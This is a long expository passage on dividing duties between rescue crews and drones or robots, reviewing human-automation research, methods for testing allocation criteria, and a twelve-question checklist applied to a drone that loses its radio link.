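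*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a 2025 position paper by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with Thai firefighters and on field trials. Many of the firefighters preferred a stable point of contact, getting updates through a dedicated drone pilot instead of directly from an autonomous drone. A coordinator explained that the drones' alerts could be ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to confirm them before acting. In the trials, firefighters found lights on the drone easy to interpret, but spoken messages added to information overload.

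Boonyard and colleagues also criticize how drones return control to people. A system may detect a sudden rise in temperature without making clear that the pilot should take over. They recommend countdown timers, a display of the system's confidence, and signals that combine sight, sound and touch. Their paper doesn't compare fixed with changing assignments, and the preference partly reflects how much people trust current drones. It still suggests that a team can change what the machines do more easily if the crew keeps talking to the same person.

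### Who decides on the change

Johnson (2025) distinguishes adaptive systems, which shift work automatically when a trigger occurs, from adaptable ones, in which people start the change. An adaptable system avoids surprising the operator, but it gives them the added task of deciding when to change.

Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, studied 87 participants who made goods with a robot in a laboratory. Either a support system allocated the tasks, or participants could revise its allocation, or they allocated the tasks themselves. Those who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. Participants seemed least satisfied when they had no influence over the allocation. When the system was involved, their satisfaction depended on how much they trusted it.

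This is a good argument for consulting operators when planners write the rules for changing assignments. It is a weaker argument for asking operators to reallocate tasks during a search, because that would add work for people who may already be overloaded. The participants also did not have to deal with a survivor or a failing drone.

### Different levels at different stages

Planners can also vary the division of work by the stage of a decision or the kind of action, under rules that everyone learns beforehand. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents three patterns of delegation for a crew supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels. In one, the automation proposes tasks and a person chooses among them. In another, a person sets goals, the automation generates tasks and starts the best one, and the person can override it once it is under way.

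Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly better throughout. The researchers then built a third that mixes the two, and two other experts judged it:

| Stage | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritises information | Can call up the detailed data |
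| Orient | Suggests what is happening and explains why | Checks or corrects the interpretation |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and gives reasons | Chooses an action, or creates a different one |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres by itself | Approves actions that are critical to safety |

The experts again preferred different levels at different stages. Four experts are too few to settle the matter, and van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated the benefits they claim for the mixed pattern. They also warn that operators may become confused about who is in control. They address this by showing the current mode on the screen and letting the crew lock critical tasks to human approval before the mission starts.

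In the version of the design that covers critical actions, the system may act after a person approves, or after a visible countdown ends without a veto. If the rescue service applied that rule to the excavator, a distracted commander could release it by not responding. The countdown would suit a drone changing course to avoid another drone, because waiting is also dangerous there, but the excavator should require explicit approval.

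### What a handover has to transfer

In a handover, one agent passes a function or duty to another during an operation. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day course for drone swarm operators where the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment saw how a handover can go wrong. The trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and monitored the scene, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

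Trainees sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, especially when switching roles, which delayed tasks. They were also unsure whether a drone would persist with a task. Stensrud and colleagues recommend an interface that shows the status of each task and who has the authority to command, and training in telling orders from remarks. They base this on observing the course and do not compare crews that switched roles with crews that did not.

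Suppose the warehouse has a second operator, who takes over the robot when the drone's battery fails. Three things have to pass between them.

| What passes | In the warehouse | What happens if it does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Control of the robot | Both operators steer it, or neither does |
| The information | The robot's track, the detour at the fallen rack, and the fact that "complete" only means the end of the route | The second operator accepts a search that has a gap |
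| The duty | Making sure that no floor goes unsearched, with permission to send the robot back | Each operator believes that the other is checking |

The function is the easiest part to transfer, since the second operator only has to pick up the controls. People can easily assume that the rest went with it. In Flip-Team, a person gives up control only when both sides agree, and the same rule would suit duties. The first operator would keep the duty until the second had named the unsearched floor and said that they now had the duty. Someone also has to tell the commander, who would otherwise call the operator with the failing drone.

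If software takes over instead, it can receive the function and the information, but Feigh and Pritchett argue against delegating responsibility to automation, so a person must keep the duty. This is a problem when high workload triggers the software. In Rauffet's swarm experiment, the software started making decisions when the operator was overloaded and least able to check them. Such a trigger should therefore also alert a second person.

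Some handovers leave no time for a conversation. If falling debris injures the first operator, the second has to take over from the records alone. The plan therefore needs to name a successor for the duty, and the robot's track has to be on a display the successor can already see.

### What may change in the east bay

Responsibility for the drones' flight paths, the order in which the aisles are searched and the landing of a failing drone can change during a search with little risk, provided that the displays show who is responsible for each. The rules on remote pilots may still limit who can take over a drone.

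The same person should remain responsible for making sure the search covers the whole bay until the bay is finished, unless that person is overloaded or hurt. They learn most of what they need to know during the search, and some of that knowledge is lost in any handover. The commander should remain responsible for declaring the bay clear throughout the mission, because the searchers and the excavator driver all act on that declaration and need to know who has the authority to make it.

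## How sets of criteria are developed and tested

Anyone who knows that the robot missed a strip of floor in the east bay can find a criterion that would have caught the mistake. A planner working before the search doesn't know what will go wrong. Suppose a checklist asks whether the operator can see which parts of the floor the robot has not searched. The writer meant gaps on a map, but a planner who has never met the writer may answer yes because the robot transmits live video, and move on.

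A set of criteria should help people other than its authors make better assignments than they would without it. Testing this requires outsiders willing to plan with the criteria, a second group that plans without them, and a way to judge which plans turned out better. Few authors do this. More often, they collect items from earlier work, sort them and ask a few experts for their opinions. This can remove a confusing question or add a missing one, but it does not show whether the planner with the live video would still answer yes.

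### From a factory method to a naval workshop

The history of one method shows how criteria are usually developed and tested. In *Allocating functions in computer integrated manufacturing* (1989), Clegg, Ravden and colleagues, who had taken part in a project under the European research programme ESPRIT, reviewed the existing ways of dividing work in highly automated factories. They described the weaknesses of these methods and set out requirements that would make a method more usable for designers. They then described a new method and assessed its potential usability, which is easier than watching designers use it.

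A NATO study group reviewed the human engineering techniques used in different countries between 1988 and 1991 and concluded that function allocation techniques were the weakest class. *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (Beevis and Essens, 1997) explains that most of these techniques only ranked people and machines against each other, as Fitts's list does, without measuring how large the difference was. As a result, few of the analyses could predict anything about how the whole system would perform.

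The group held a workshop to improve matters, but the participants discussed no new techniques. They agreed on the need to test allocation decisions as early as possible, and recommended computer simulation, quick prototypes, simulations of part of a task, and simulators with real operators.

In the same year Older, Waterson and Clegg published *A Critical Assessment of Task Allocation Methods and Their Applicability*. They collected the opinions of practitioners who used such methods in systems design, and found that Fitts's list, or some variant of it, was still the most widely used technique 46 years after it appeared. Clegg's factory method had by then been available for eight years. Explaining what is wrong with an old set of criteria is evidently not enough to make practitioners adopt a new one.

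The group's own alternative was already under way. In August 1997 Waterson, Older and Clegg (1997), in *Further Development of a New Method for Task Allocation in Complex Systems*, presented it at a conference in San Francisco, and the full version appeared in 2002 as *A Sociotechnical Method for Designing Work Systems*, by Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg. Its structure reflects what the group now required of a method. It had to deal with the whole work system before any single task, divide work among people as well as between people and machines, and give the system's future users a way to weigh the options. The method has three main stages:

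1. Decide how to organise the work system as a whole.
2. Divide the tasks among the people.
3. Divide the tasks that involve technology between people and machines.

Users work in stages through criteria for designing jobs, the organisation and the technology. The order of the stages affects the result. A rescue service that started with the third stage would probably give the floor of the east bay to the robot and leave the operator with whatever remained. If it started with the first, it would ask whether someone who isn't flying anything should check the search, and in the second stage it would give that job to a particular person. By the third stage, the planners would know that this person needs a map of the gaps, and a robot that only reported "search complete" would look inadequate.

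People from outside the research group used the method at a workshop to redesign part of a naval command and control system, the arrangement of people and equipment through which a crew follows events and decides how to respond. The researchers offered the participants' views as a preliminary evaluation. The workshop is evidence that other people can work through the stages, at least with help, but their opinions are not enough to establish whether a second group would have produced the same redesign or whether a crew would have worked better with it.

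The researchers then broadened their work instead of repeating the trial on a larger scale. Clegg, Robinson and colleagues developed a method for predicting malfunctions in sociotechnical systems in *Applying organizational psychology as a design science*. *Systems scenarios* (Hughes, Clegg and colleagues, 2017) offered a tool to help people design work systems. Waterson later studied responsibility itself in the work with Baber on responsibility points. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, which includes function allocation among its themes, applies Clegg's principles to a customer service system run by several teams. It also identifies requirements for future methods and tools, as Clegg and colleagues had done when they started thirty years earlier.

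Sociotechnical researchers blame the limited use of such tools partly on the tools themselves. Some cover too little, are hard to use, don't transfer from one setting to another, or describe problems without suggesting a design. Designers who use them often start late, after much of the technology has been chosen.

### Collecting the items

Recent authors have developed their criteria in several ways, including by reviewing experiments. In *Mastering a robot workforce*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2025) reviewed research on one person supervising several machines, as a warehouse operator does. From 658 records, they selected 44 studies and examined the mix of robots, the roles of people and robots, the design of the interface, and the effects on performance. They condensed the findings into a checklist for designing and evaluating such systems.

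A checklist like this is useful because its items come from observed effects on people, but it is limited by what the studies examined. If researchers measured attention and workload but never asked who was accountable for a missed survivor, a review of their results would not produce a question about accountability. The summary published by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health presents the checklist as practical but mentions no trial of it with designers.

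Another way is to adapt established principles. In *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory*, Ang, Sankaran and Liu reviewed principles from seven decades of sociotechnical research, including Clegg's. They revised the principles because the older theory assumed that people adapt to fairly stable technology, whereas a robot that learns also adapts to people. The researchers observed the design of human–robot teams over three years. They each judged separately which principles were relevant, then debated the results face to face in several rounds.

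They kept 26 existing principles, some in modified form, and added eight: adaptive autonomy, agility and responsiveness, management of cognitive workload, ethical considerations, transparency and explainability, collaborative sensemaking, trustworthiness, and management of unpredictability. They grouped all 34 under seven themes.

Ang and colleagues regard their combined expertise as robust validation. It is a reasonable basis for deciding what to include, but the same three people selected, modified and approved the principles. Most of the 34 principles are also too general for an assignment to fail them. Their principle of autonomy, for instance, concerns people's ability to control their tasks and outcomes and take responsibility for them. One planner might ask whether the operator can halt the robot, and another whether the team can choose its own shifts, so the result of testing the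 principle would depend partly on the planner's question.

A third source is the requirements that engineers and regulators have already written. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, started with 72 documents, read 42 in full and kept 14, including standards from NASA, the FAA and the International Organization for Standardization. Two researchers separately extracted requirements for teamwork and initially agreed on 87% of them. They resolved the rest, with a third researcher's help on ambiguous ones, and ended up with 361 requirements.

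They sorted these using the categories of a NASA standard because its entries were concrete. They broadened a category when few requirements matched it and narrowed it when its requirements clearly differed, until every requirement had a place. The final set has six categories and 21 subcategories, seven of which have no counterpart in the NASA standard. One subcategory, "responsibility delineation", contains an FAA requirement that the system indicate whether a person or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time.

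Five specialists then reviewed the taxonomy: two academics, two people from large robotics companies and one from a space agency. Their comments led to changes, such as replacing "provision", which had confused them, with "visibility". They also questioned the assumption, behind many of the requirements, that people control robots. A robot may sometimes have to guide a person, or temporarily override one, when time is short.

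Mavridou and colleagues went further and tested the finished taxonomy on 448 requirements from 19 sources they had not used to build it. The sources covered six fields, including emergency response. Of the requirements, 412 (92%) fitted an existing subcategory. The other 36 fitted one of the six main categories but none of its subcategories. Six of these concerned the robot's performance, 21 its social manner and ability to keep people engaged, and nine the conditions for explaining robots and accepting them as teammates.

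Only 13 of the 361 requirements in the first collection and 16 of the 448 in the second concern who is responsible for what, which is under 4% of each. In emergency response, four of the 61 requirements concerned responsibility, while 30 concerned the robots' basic capabilities and constraints on their operators. Mavridou and colleagues see the sparse subcategories as gaps in current practice. That seems likely for responsibility, where the proportion is similar in both collections. It is less certain for recovery from failures, which they also list as a consistent gap, because the first collection had 11 such requirements and the second had one. Comparisons between fields also need care, because the published totals for the six fields add up to 482 instead of 448.

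A rescue service could compare its warehouse plan with the 21 subcategories to see which ones the plan did not address, but it might still miss the problem. If the plan contained the line "the operator supervises the robot", a planner would count responsibility as covered, even though nobody had the duty to check for gaps or the map needed to do so.

### Changing a set as people use it

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) comes from an EU-funded aviation project and is for people with little or no training in human factors. Its developers aimed for 80% of the results at 20% of the cost, and advise organisations with more expertise to use fuller methods. Users go through three phases:

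1. Describe the current system, its tasks, and the people, equipment and rules around them.
2. Decide which tasks to give to the new assistant, using discussion topics and seven design principles.
3. Assess the proposal for risks to cooperation, using questions matched to the type of task, and record how to avoid or reduce each risk.

The developers drew on coactive design and on the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, and refined the framework while two teams in the same project were using it. One team was designing an assistant for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. The developers interviewed this team, read its report, and visited control centres in Sweden and France. The other team was designing an assistant for stabilised approaches, in which an aircraft settles on the right path and speed before landing. This team used a more mature version of the framework and discussed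 it with the developers throughout.

The general advice in the first phase proved too vague, so the developers recommended hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal down into smaller and smaller tasks, and added a guide to interviewing. Users also needed help thinking about people when they allocated tasks, so the second phase includes topics and principles. For the third phase, the teams wanted a list of risks to start from, so the developers wrote the questions.

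Of the recent sets described here, SafeTeam has the clearest record of users changing the content. Letting users do this is likely to reveal questions that a stranger would misread. However, both teams belonged to the project and could ask the developers what they meant, unlike a team that downloads the document. No second group designed the same assistants without the framework, so nobody knows whether it improved them.

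### Asking experts about Interdependence and Trust Analysis

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extend the colour-coded ability table from coactive design. For each role, performer or supporter, they add two more questions, so that a planner considers three things:

- Competence: can they do it?
- Willingness: will they do it?
- External factors: do the circumstances and permissions allow it?

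Willingness depends on the role as well as the person. Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe someone who is willing to carry a light object alone but not with a robot, and who may accept the robot's help when the object is heavy. In the warehouse, the operator might be able and allowed to send the robot back for the missing strip, but reluctant to do it while the commander is waiting for the excavator. A table of abilities alone would not show this reluctance. Designers can use the question about external factors to record what a machine is not allowed to do even if it could, such as deciding whom to save.

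The researchers evaluated the table in two interviews with two participants each and a focus group with five experts, using a search and rescue scenario as the example. They then grouped the comments into themes. The table showed potential for helping teammates make decisions and communicate about them. Participants' comments also suggested a trade-off between how useful the analysis is and how much effort it takes, and that a guided conversation might work better than leaving people to fill in the table themselves.

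For 20 tasks and two agents, each rated as performer and as supporter, the original table needs 80 ratings, or 240 with three questions for each. A team of five agents would need many more. Few commanders could enter that many ratings between a call-out and a search, so a service would have to do most of the work beforehand. The interviews and focus group are good evidence about this kind of burden, but they provide no evidence that two planners would enter the same ratings or that a team would search better afterwards.

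| Set of criteria | Source of the items | Who tested it | What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical method (2002) | Earlier methods and sociotechnical research | Participants in a naval redesign workshop | Their views of the method | A worked redesign and a preliminary evaluation |
| Robot-supervision checklist | 44 studies | No trial mentioned | – | – |
| 34 sociotechnical principles | Earlier principles and the researchers' experience | The three researchers | Relevance to human–robot teams | 26 principles kept, 8 added |
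| Teamwork taxonomy | 361 requirements from 14 sources | Five experts, and two researchers who sorted new requirements | Clarity, agreement and coverage | 94% initial agreement, 412 of 448 requirements classified |
| SafeTeam framework | Earlier methods and two aviation projects | The two project teams | Where users needed more help | New instructions, principles and questions |
| Interdependence and Trust Analysis | Coactive design and research on trust | Four interviewees and a focus group of five | Opinions of its usefulness | Promising, but with a trade-off between usefulness and effort |

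Nobody in the table compared assignments made with a set to assignments made without it.

### Four tests that would settle more

The easiest way to test a set of criteria is to have several people apply it independently to the same plan and see whether they agree. If one concludes that the operator can check the robot's search and another concludes that the operator can't, the outcome depends on who applied the criteria.

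The percentage of matching answers can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two planners each answer yes to nine questions in ten. Even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two planners agree on 90% of questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

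Mavridou and colleagues report 94% initial agreement on sorting the 448 requirements. Because there are so many subcategories, chance agreement would be only around 8% if both sorters used them about as often as the final counts suggest, and κ would be about 0.93. That is excellent, but it only covers agreement on what kind of requirement a sentence is. Judging whether an operator has time to check a search is harder. The sorters also apparently belonged to the project, so people outside it might agree less often.

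Planners will agree more on some criteria than on others. *Integrated System Design*, an extension of cognitive work analysis, has six questions about what limits how work can be assigned. They cover compliance with rules, safety and reliability, access to information and controls, coordination, competencies, and workload. On a maritime surveillance aircraft, regulations require the captain to be one of the flying crew, so any task that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons, has to go to the flying crew. Two planners who know the regulations should agree on that, but they could easily disagree about whether a workload is manageable. *Integrated System Design* leaves validation and a check of its feasibility in industry to future work.

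Agreement isn't enough, because everybody can misread a question in the same way. A second test is whether the criteria pick out the plans that led to known accidents. Hindsight biases this test, since anyone who knows how Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe will find fault with a test car whose single operator had to watch the road for hours.

The people applying the criteria should therefore see only what planners knew at the time, with names and outcomes removed. They also need plans that did not end in an accident, because a set of criteria that flagged every plan would flag all 20 plans that preceded accidents and still be useless. A set that flagged 16 of those 20 plans and only 5 of 20 uneventful ones would be distinguishing between them. Some of the uneventful plans will have been bad but lucky, so nobody should expect a perfect score. None of the evaluations in the table includes this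 test. Mavridou and colleagues measured how many written requirements their taxonomy covers, not how many causes of accidents it covers.

The third test uses simulation, as the NATO workshop recommended. Users rank several plans by the criteria, and then crews carry out each plan in a simulator. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders match:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of plans and d is the difference between a plan's predicted and actual rank. If the plans predicted to come first to fifth actually come second, first, third, fifth and fourth, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A random order of five plans would do as well one time in 15, so a convincing test needs more plans.

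The simulation must also be independent of the criteria. For example, the Schiphol and Georgia Tech programs could not test a criterion that penalises mismatches between authority and responsibility, because their own rules added the extra monitoring that such mismatches are supposed to cause. In a simulator with real operators, some would skip the monitoring and others would find a quicker way to do it. No evaluation in the table includes this test either.

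The last test is how a set of criteria affects the final design. A planner can answer every question correctly and still leave the plan unchanged. The naval workshop and SafeTeam come closest to this test because people used the sets on real design problems. Johnson and colleagues also changed how their robot grasped objects after thinking about what the operator needed to see. But none of these cases included a comparison with equally capable people who spent the same time on the same problem without the set. Two hours of discussing who does what might improve a plan even if the criteria were poor.

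### A trial with 52 planning teams

A trial could answer the main question with 156 people in 52 planning teams of three. Each team would include someone who has commanded searches, someone who has operated drones or robots, and someone who plans shifts. None of the participants would have helped write the criteria, and no two teams would come from the same station.

The researchers would give the criteria to 26 randomly chosen teams. The other 26 would use their service's ordinary task list, then review their plan for risks until they had also worked for two hours. First, every team would assess the same finished plan for a different building. The teams with the criteria would answer the questions in them, giving 26 independent sets of answers for measuring agreement, and the others would comment freely.

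Each team would then use the same file of floor plans, equipment manuals and a list of available staff to plan a search of a collapsed warehouse. People who had not seen the criteria would write the file and hide in it ten faults taken from reports of real incidents. For example, a status message might have two meanings, or the manual might give no miss rate for the thermal detector. Teams would submit their plans on a common form that did not reveal whether they had used the criteria.

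Three trained crews would each carry out every plan in a simulator, for 156 runs in total. A battery would fail, the robot would detour, and the operator would become unavailable, at times that varied between runs. The main measure would be the share of 20 simulated survivors that a crew found before releasing the excavator. Averaging this over the three runs of each plan would give one score per planning team.

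The number of teams follows from the size of the improvement that would be worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With d = 0.8, n is 24.5, and a correction for small samples brings it to 26. If scores typically varied by 15 percentage points, the trial could detect an improvement of 12 points, or between two and three more survivors out of 20. Detecting a d of 0.5 would take 64 teams per group. The smaller trial would therefore be able to miss a modest benefit, and a result showing no difference would not prove that the criteria were useless.

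| Measure | How to obtain it | What would count against the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors found before release | Average of three simulator runs per plan | No more than with the ordinary task list |
| Time until release | Same runs | A delay long enough to endanger people elsewhere on the site |
| Hidden faults resolved | Two assessors read the plans without knowing the group | No more than in the comparison group |
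| Agreement between users | Kappa for 26 teams judging the same finished plan | Below 0.6, a conventional and somewhat arbitrary limit |
| Lasting effect | Each service's standing plans a year later | No change in who holds which duty |

The time until release matters because a team could find every simulated survivor by never letting the excavator start. The researchers would have to set the acceptable delay and publish their analysis plan before the first run. They would also need to keep the criteria unchanged during the trial, even if they saw a way to improve them, and test any new version on new teams.

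The two cheaper tests should come first. Ten people working separately could apply the criteria to a few finished plans in an afternoon, and a second group could sort 40 anonymous plans into those that preceded accidents and those that didn't. If the ten gave contradictory answers, or the second group did no better than chance, the developers could rewrite the criteria before booking a simulator.

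## What a usable set of questions must contain

A rescue service that has to plan searches today cannot wait for a trial with 52 planning teams. It can use a set of questions in the meantime, provided that it treats them as provisional. The twelve questions below were written for this reference by combining the four views. Nobody has yet validated them or put them through any of the tests for sets of criteria.

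The ability question comes from the view that each function should go to whichever side performs it better. The questions about information, time, authority, workload and support come from matching responsibility to ability. Those about the outcome, the decision point and the organisation come from the sociotechnical view, and those about the duty holder and the record come from the demand for a named person. The handover question comes from research on changing assignments during a mission.

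Planners ask all twelve questions about one duty in one situation, such as searching the east bay for heat while a drone's radio link is down. If any answer is "no", the service has to redesign a machine, a display or a rule, move the duty to another role, or add a person. If none of these is possible, it has to ban the team from using the machine in that way.

| Topic | Question | Evidence that answers it | What a "no" requires |
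|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the plan state the worst result that this duty exists to prevent? | A sentence saying who could be hurt and how, agreed with the commander | A ban until someone writes it, since the other answers depend on it |
| Decision point | Does the plan list every choice that a person or machine makes on the way to that result? | The maker's description of the software, checked by causing faults in a trial | Redesign, so that the machine asks or follows a rule the service has chosen |
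| Duty holder | Does one person hold the duty and know it? | That person's own description of the duty, without the plan in hand | Another role, or a briefing if the right person had not heard |
| Ability | Can the holder do what the duty takes? | Results from exercises with realistic faults | Training, or another role |
| Information | Can the holder see what they need at the moment they need it? | A trial with the real display | Redesign, or a ban if nothing can supply the information |
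| Time | Can the holder notice, decide and act before the harm is irreversible? | Timed exercises, judged by the slow runs | Redesign that delays the harm, or a ban |
| Authority | May the holder stop the harmful action without asking anyone? | The written rule, and a drill in which the holder uses it | A new rule, or another role |
| Workload | Can the holder still do all this in the busiest minute, with every other duty included? | A timeline of all the holder's tasks, and an exercise with two faults at once | Another role, fewer machines, or a ban |
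| Support | Do teammates, including machines, send what the holder needs without being asked? | A list of messages and senders, checked in an exercise | Redesign of the messages, or a new task for a teammate |
| Handover | Can a named successor take over if the holder is busy or hurt? | A rehearsal without warning | Another role, or a ban when the crew is too small |
| Organisation | Have the maker, buyer, planner and technician supplied what the duty relies on? | Test reports, the purchase specification, the staffing plan and maintenance records | Redesign or a new contract term, and a ban until it takes effect |
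| Record | Could an outsider work out afterwards who knew and decided what? | Someone who missed a drill reconstructs it from the records alone | Redesign of what the machines and people record |

Most of this evidence comes from watching people, because a plan can contain the right sentence for every row and still not work. For example, a signed statement that the operator understands the duty is weak evidence that the operator could describe it.

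### A drone that loses its radio link

A drone's radio link carries commands from the pilot and sends back status reports and pictures. The FAA's glossary defines a lost-link procedure as measures settled in advance to keep the flight safe when the link fails. It also says the flight must be terminated if the link cannot be established. This procedure protects people from the aircraft, but a search team also has to know what happens to the search when the link is lost.

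Robots that stopped as soon as they lost contact would get much less searching done where radio works badly. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings, the designers expected links to fail. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes how Team MARBLE's robots carried on with the mission when they lost contact. When two of them came within range of each other, they shared where they had been and where they planned to go. In the 60-minute final run, the human supervisor intervened directly only five times.

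Suppose the rescue service makes the same choice. Its plan reads: "The operator is responsible for the search of the east bay and deals with any lost link. A drone without a link continues its route." The thermal drone then flies behind a steel rack.

1. At minute 0, the link fails. A red symbol appears on the drone's panel, but the operator is driving the ground robot off a snagged cable.
2. At minute 2, the drone finds a faint warm patch. Its software is 40% confident that the patch is a person. It scans again, reaches 45%, and discards the detection.
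3. At minute 4, the drone comes out from behind the rack and the link returns. The red symbol disappears, and the commander's map shades the whole bay as searched.
4. At minute 5, the robot is free. The operator sees a fully shaded map with no warm spots on it and reports that the thermal search is complete.

The discarded patch was a person lying under dust. The software's rule resembles one in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), which studies a single operator searching with several drones. In that system, a detection above a high confidence threshold stops the drone until the operator has dealt with it. A detection that passes only a lower threshold makes the drone scan again and sends the operator a temporary alert, which she can check if she has time. If the second scan stays below the high threshold, the drone dismisses the detection. This is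 a sensible way to save a busy operator's attention, but it relies on the alert arriving, and here the link was down, so nobody had the chance to look at the patch.

The table applies all twelve questions to the plan and to a revised version.

| Topic | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes. Someone alive is under the slabs when lifting starts. | Unchanged |
| Decision point | No. The plan covers the drone's choice to continue, but not its choice to discard a warm patch. | Without a link, the drone discards nothing. |
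| Duty holder | Yes, the operator. | The search coordinator holds the duty for any floor scanned without a link. |
| Ability | Yes. Operators handled lost links well in exercises with one drone. | The coordinator has practised on recorded thermal images. |
| Information | Yes. The panel shows the red symbol while the link is down. | The floor stays orange on the map until someone has reviewed its images. |
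| Time | Yes. The excavator is ten minutes away, and reviewing the images takes four. | Yes, because a lock holds the excavator until the review is finished. |
| Authority | Yes. The operator may declare any floor unsearched. | The coordinator may do the same. |
| Workload | No. The robot takes all of the operator's attention for five minutes. | The coordinator flies and drives nothing. |
| Support | No. The map shades the floor as if someone had checked it. | The drone reports the gap in its link and sends the stored images. |
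| Handover | No. The plan names no successor. | The operator takes over, after landing the drones. |
| Organisation | No. Nobody asked the maker what the software does without a link. | The maker has described it, and the service has tested it. |
| Record | No. The drone deletes the images of patches it discards. | The drone keeps them, along with the times when the link failed and returned. |

The workload question shows that the duty has been given to the wrong person. Planners who examined one machine at a time would approve the assignment, because the operator passes the questions on ability, information, time and authority for the drone alone. Manufacturers' instructions encourage this mistake. For its X10 drone, Skydio (2024) advises that a remote pilot can detect a weakening link from poorer video or delayed controls and should then fly to an area with a better signal. This advice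 works for someone watching one drone, but not for someone who is also freeing a robot from a cable.

A second operator would not have been enough, because the software would still have discarded the patch before anyone saw it. Asking the decision-point question reveals that fault, and fixing it requires changing the drone. The revised plan also changes the duty, because nobody could carry out a duty to control the drone during the four minutes without a link. The coordinator's duty is instead to make sure that the team does not treat the floor as clear until a person has looked at the images, which is possible whether or not the link returns.

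The teamwork taxonomy's questions about failure are a useful check on this division. Mavridou and colleagues want the plan to specify who stabilises the situation, who diagnoses it and who decides what happens next when a machine's performance degrades. In the revised plan, the drone stabilises itself by keeping its height and returning to its last point of contact after five minutes. The coordinator diagnoses the gap from the stored images, and the commander decides whether to order another pass.

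The new role requires a trained person from the service, but experience from the Subterranean Challenge suggests that it is often worth filling. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that the rules allowed only one person to communicate with the deployed robots, in order to limit human intervention and encourage autonomy. According to *NeBula* (2021), Team CoSTAR found that a single supervisor of a large, mixed team became a bottleneck even when the link worked, and its software took over some of the supervisor's tasks. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) reports that Team Explorer instead had helpers remind its operator to complete certain tasks, so that the operator could concentrate on the robots. These accounts describe what the teams did and do not compare supervisors who had help with supervisors who did not.

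The competition was also easier than a rescue because the scoring system immediately showed operators whether a reported object had earned a point, as *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes. A rescue team that wrongly discards a warm patch gets no such signal. In the same trials, any robot could continue another's unfinished exploration, but the warehouse team has only one thermal camera, so neither the robot nor the mapping drone could take over an unfinished thermal search.

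If a small service has no coordinator to send, the answer to the workload question stays "no" and the service must ban the mode. Its drone would then turn back as soon as the link failed, and the floor behind the rack would stay marked as unsearched. The longer search could also lead to a death, but the commander would know that the floor had not been searched.

### Setting the outcome and the limits

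The questions must include one about the outcome, because planners can go wrong by borrowing the answer from another field. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) lists hazards for a search-and-rescue swarm in a sparsely populated area and gives each a severity and a target rate. Loss of the command link is "major", with a target below one in 100,000 flight hours. Failure to detect the missing person is "minor", with a target below one in 1,000. These targets allow the swarm to miss the person a hundred times as often as it loses the link.

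Those ratings follow an aviation risk method and are reasonable for assessing harm the aircraft might do to people on the ground or in other aircraft. In the warehouse, however, an excavator starts work based on the search results, and missing a person is the worst outcome on the list. A service that copied the table would put most of its effort into keeping the link and little into what the team concludes when the link is lost.

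Time limits need the same care. An FAA study of unmanned aircraft in en-route airspace suggested that air traffic controllers should get lost-link information within two minutes, and that the aircraft should not turn for at least four minutes after controllers receive its route. The form is a good model because it specifies who must know what and how soon, but the numbers are for aircraft cruising between airports. For the warehouse, planners would start from the earliest moment lifting could begin, then subtract the four minutes the review takes and a margin in case the coordinator is slow.

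### Who answers, and when

The person who writes a plan should not be the only one to answer the questions, because they already know what every sentence was meant to say. The person who will hold the duty should answer those about ability, information, time and workload, preferably after an exercise. The commander should answer those about the outcome and authority, and the maker or the buyer has to supply facts about the software. A planner from another station could then review the answers and reject any "yes" given without evidence.

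They should write their answers separately before they discuss them. Disagreement is useful because it often reveals that people have different ideas of the same job. *RACI Charting Basics and Analysis* (2016), a guide to responsibility charts from the Association of American Medical Colleges, distinguishes what a person thinks the job is, what others expect of that person, and what the person actually does. In the warehouse, the operator may believe that the drone reports its own gaps while the commander believes that the operator checks for them, and an exercise would show that nobody is checking.

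That kind of exercise can usually settle conflicting answers about a fact. If two people agree on the facts but disagree about whether a delay or a risk is acceptable, more testing will not help. The chief officer should settle the disagreement before any call-out and record the reason. Until the chief officer decides, the more cautious answer applies.

Answers to different questions can also conflict. A second operator reduces workload but creates a handover, and a fuller record may give a busy person more to type. Which matters more depends on the outcome. If a log entry would take the coordinator's eyes off the thermal images, the software should write the entry.

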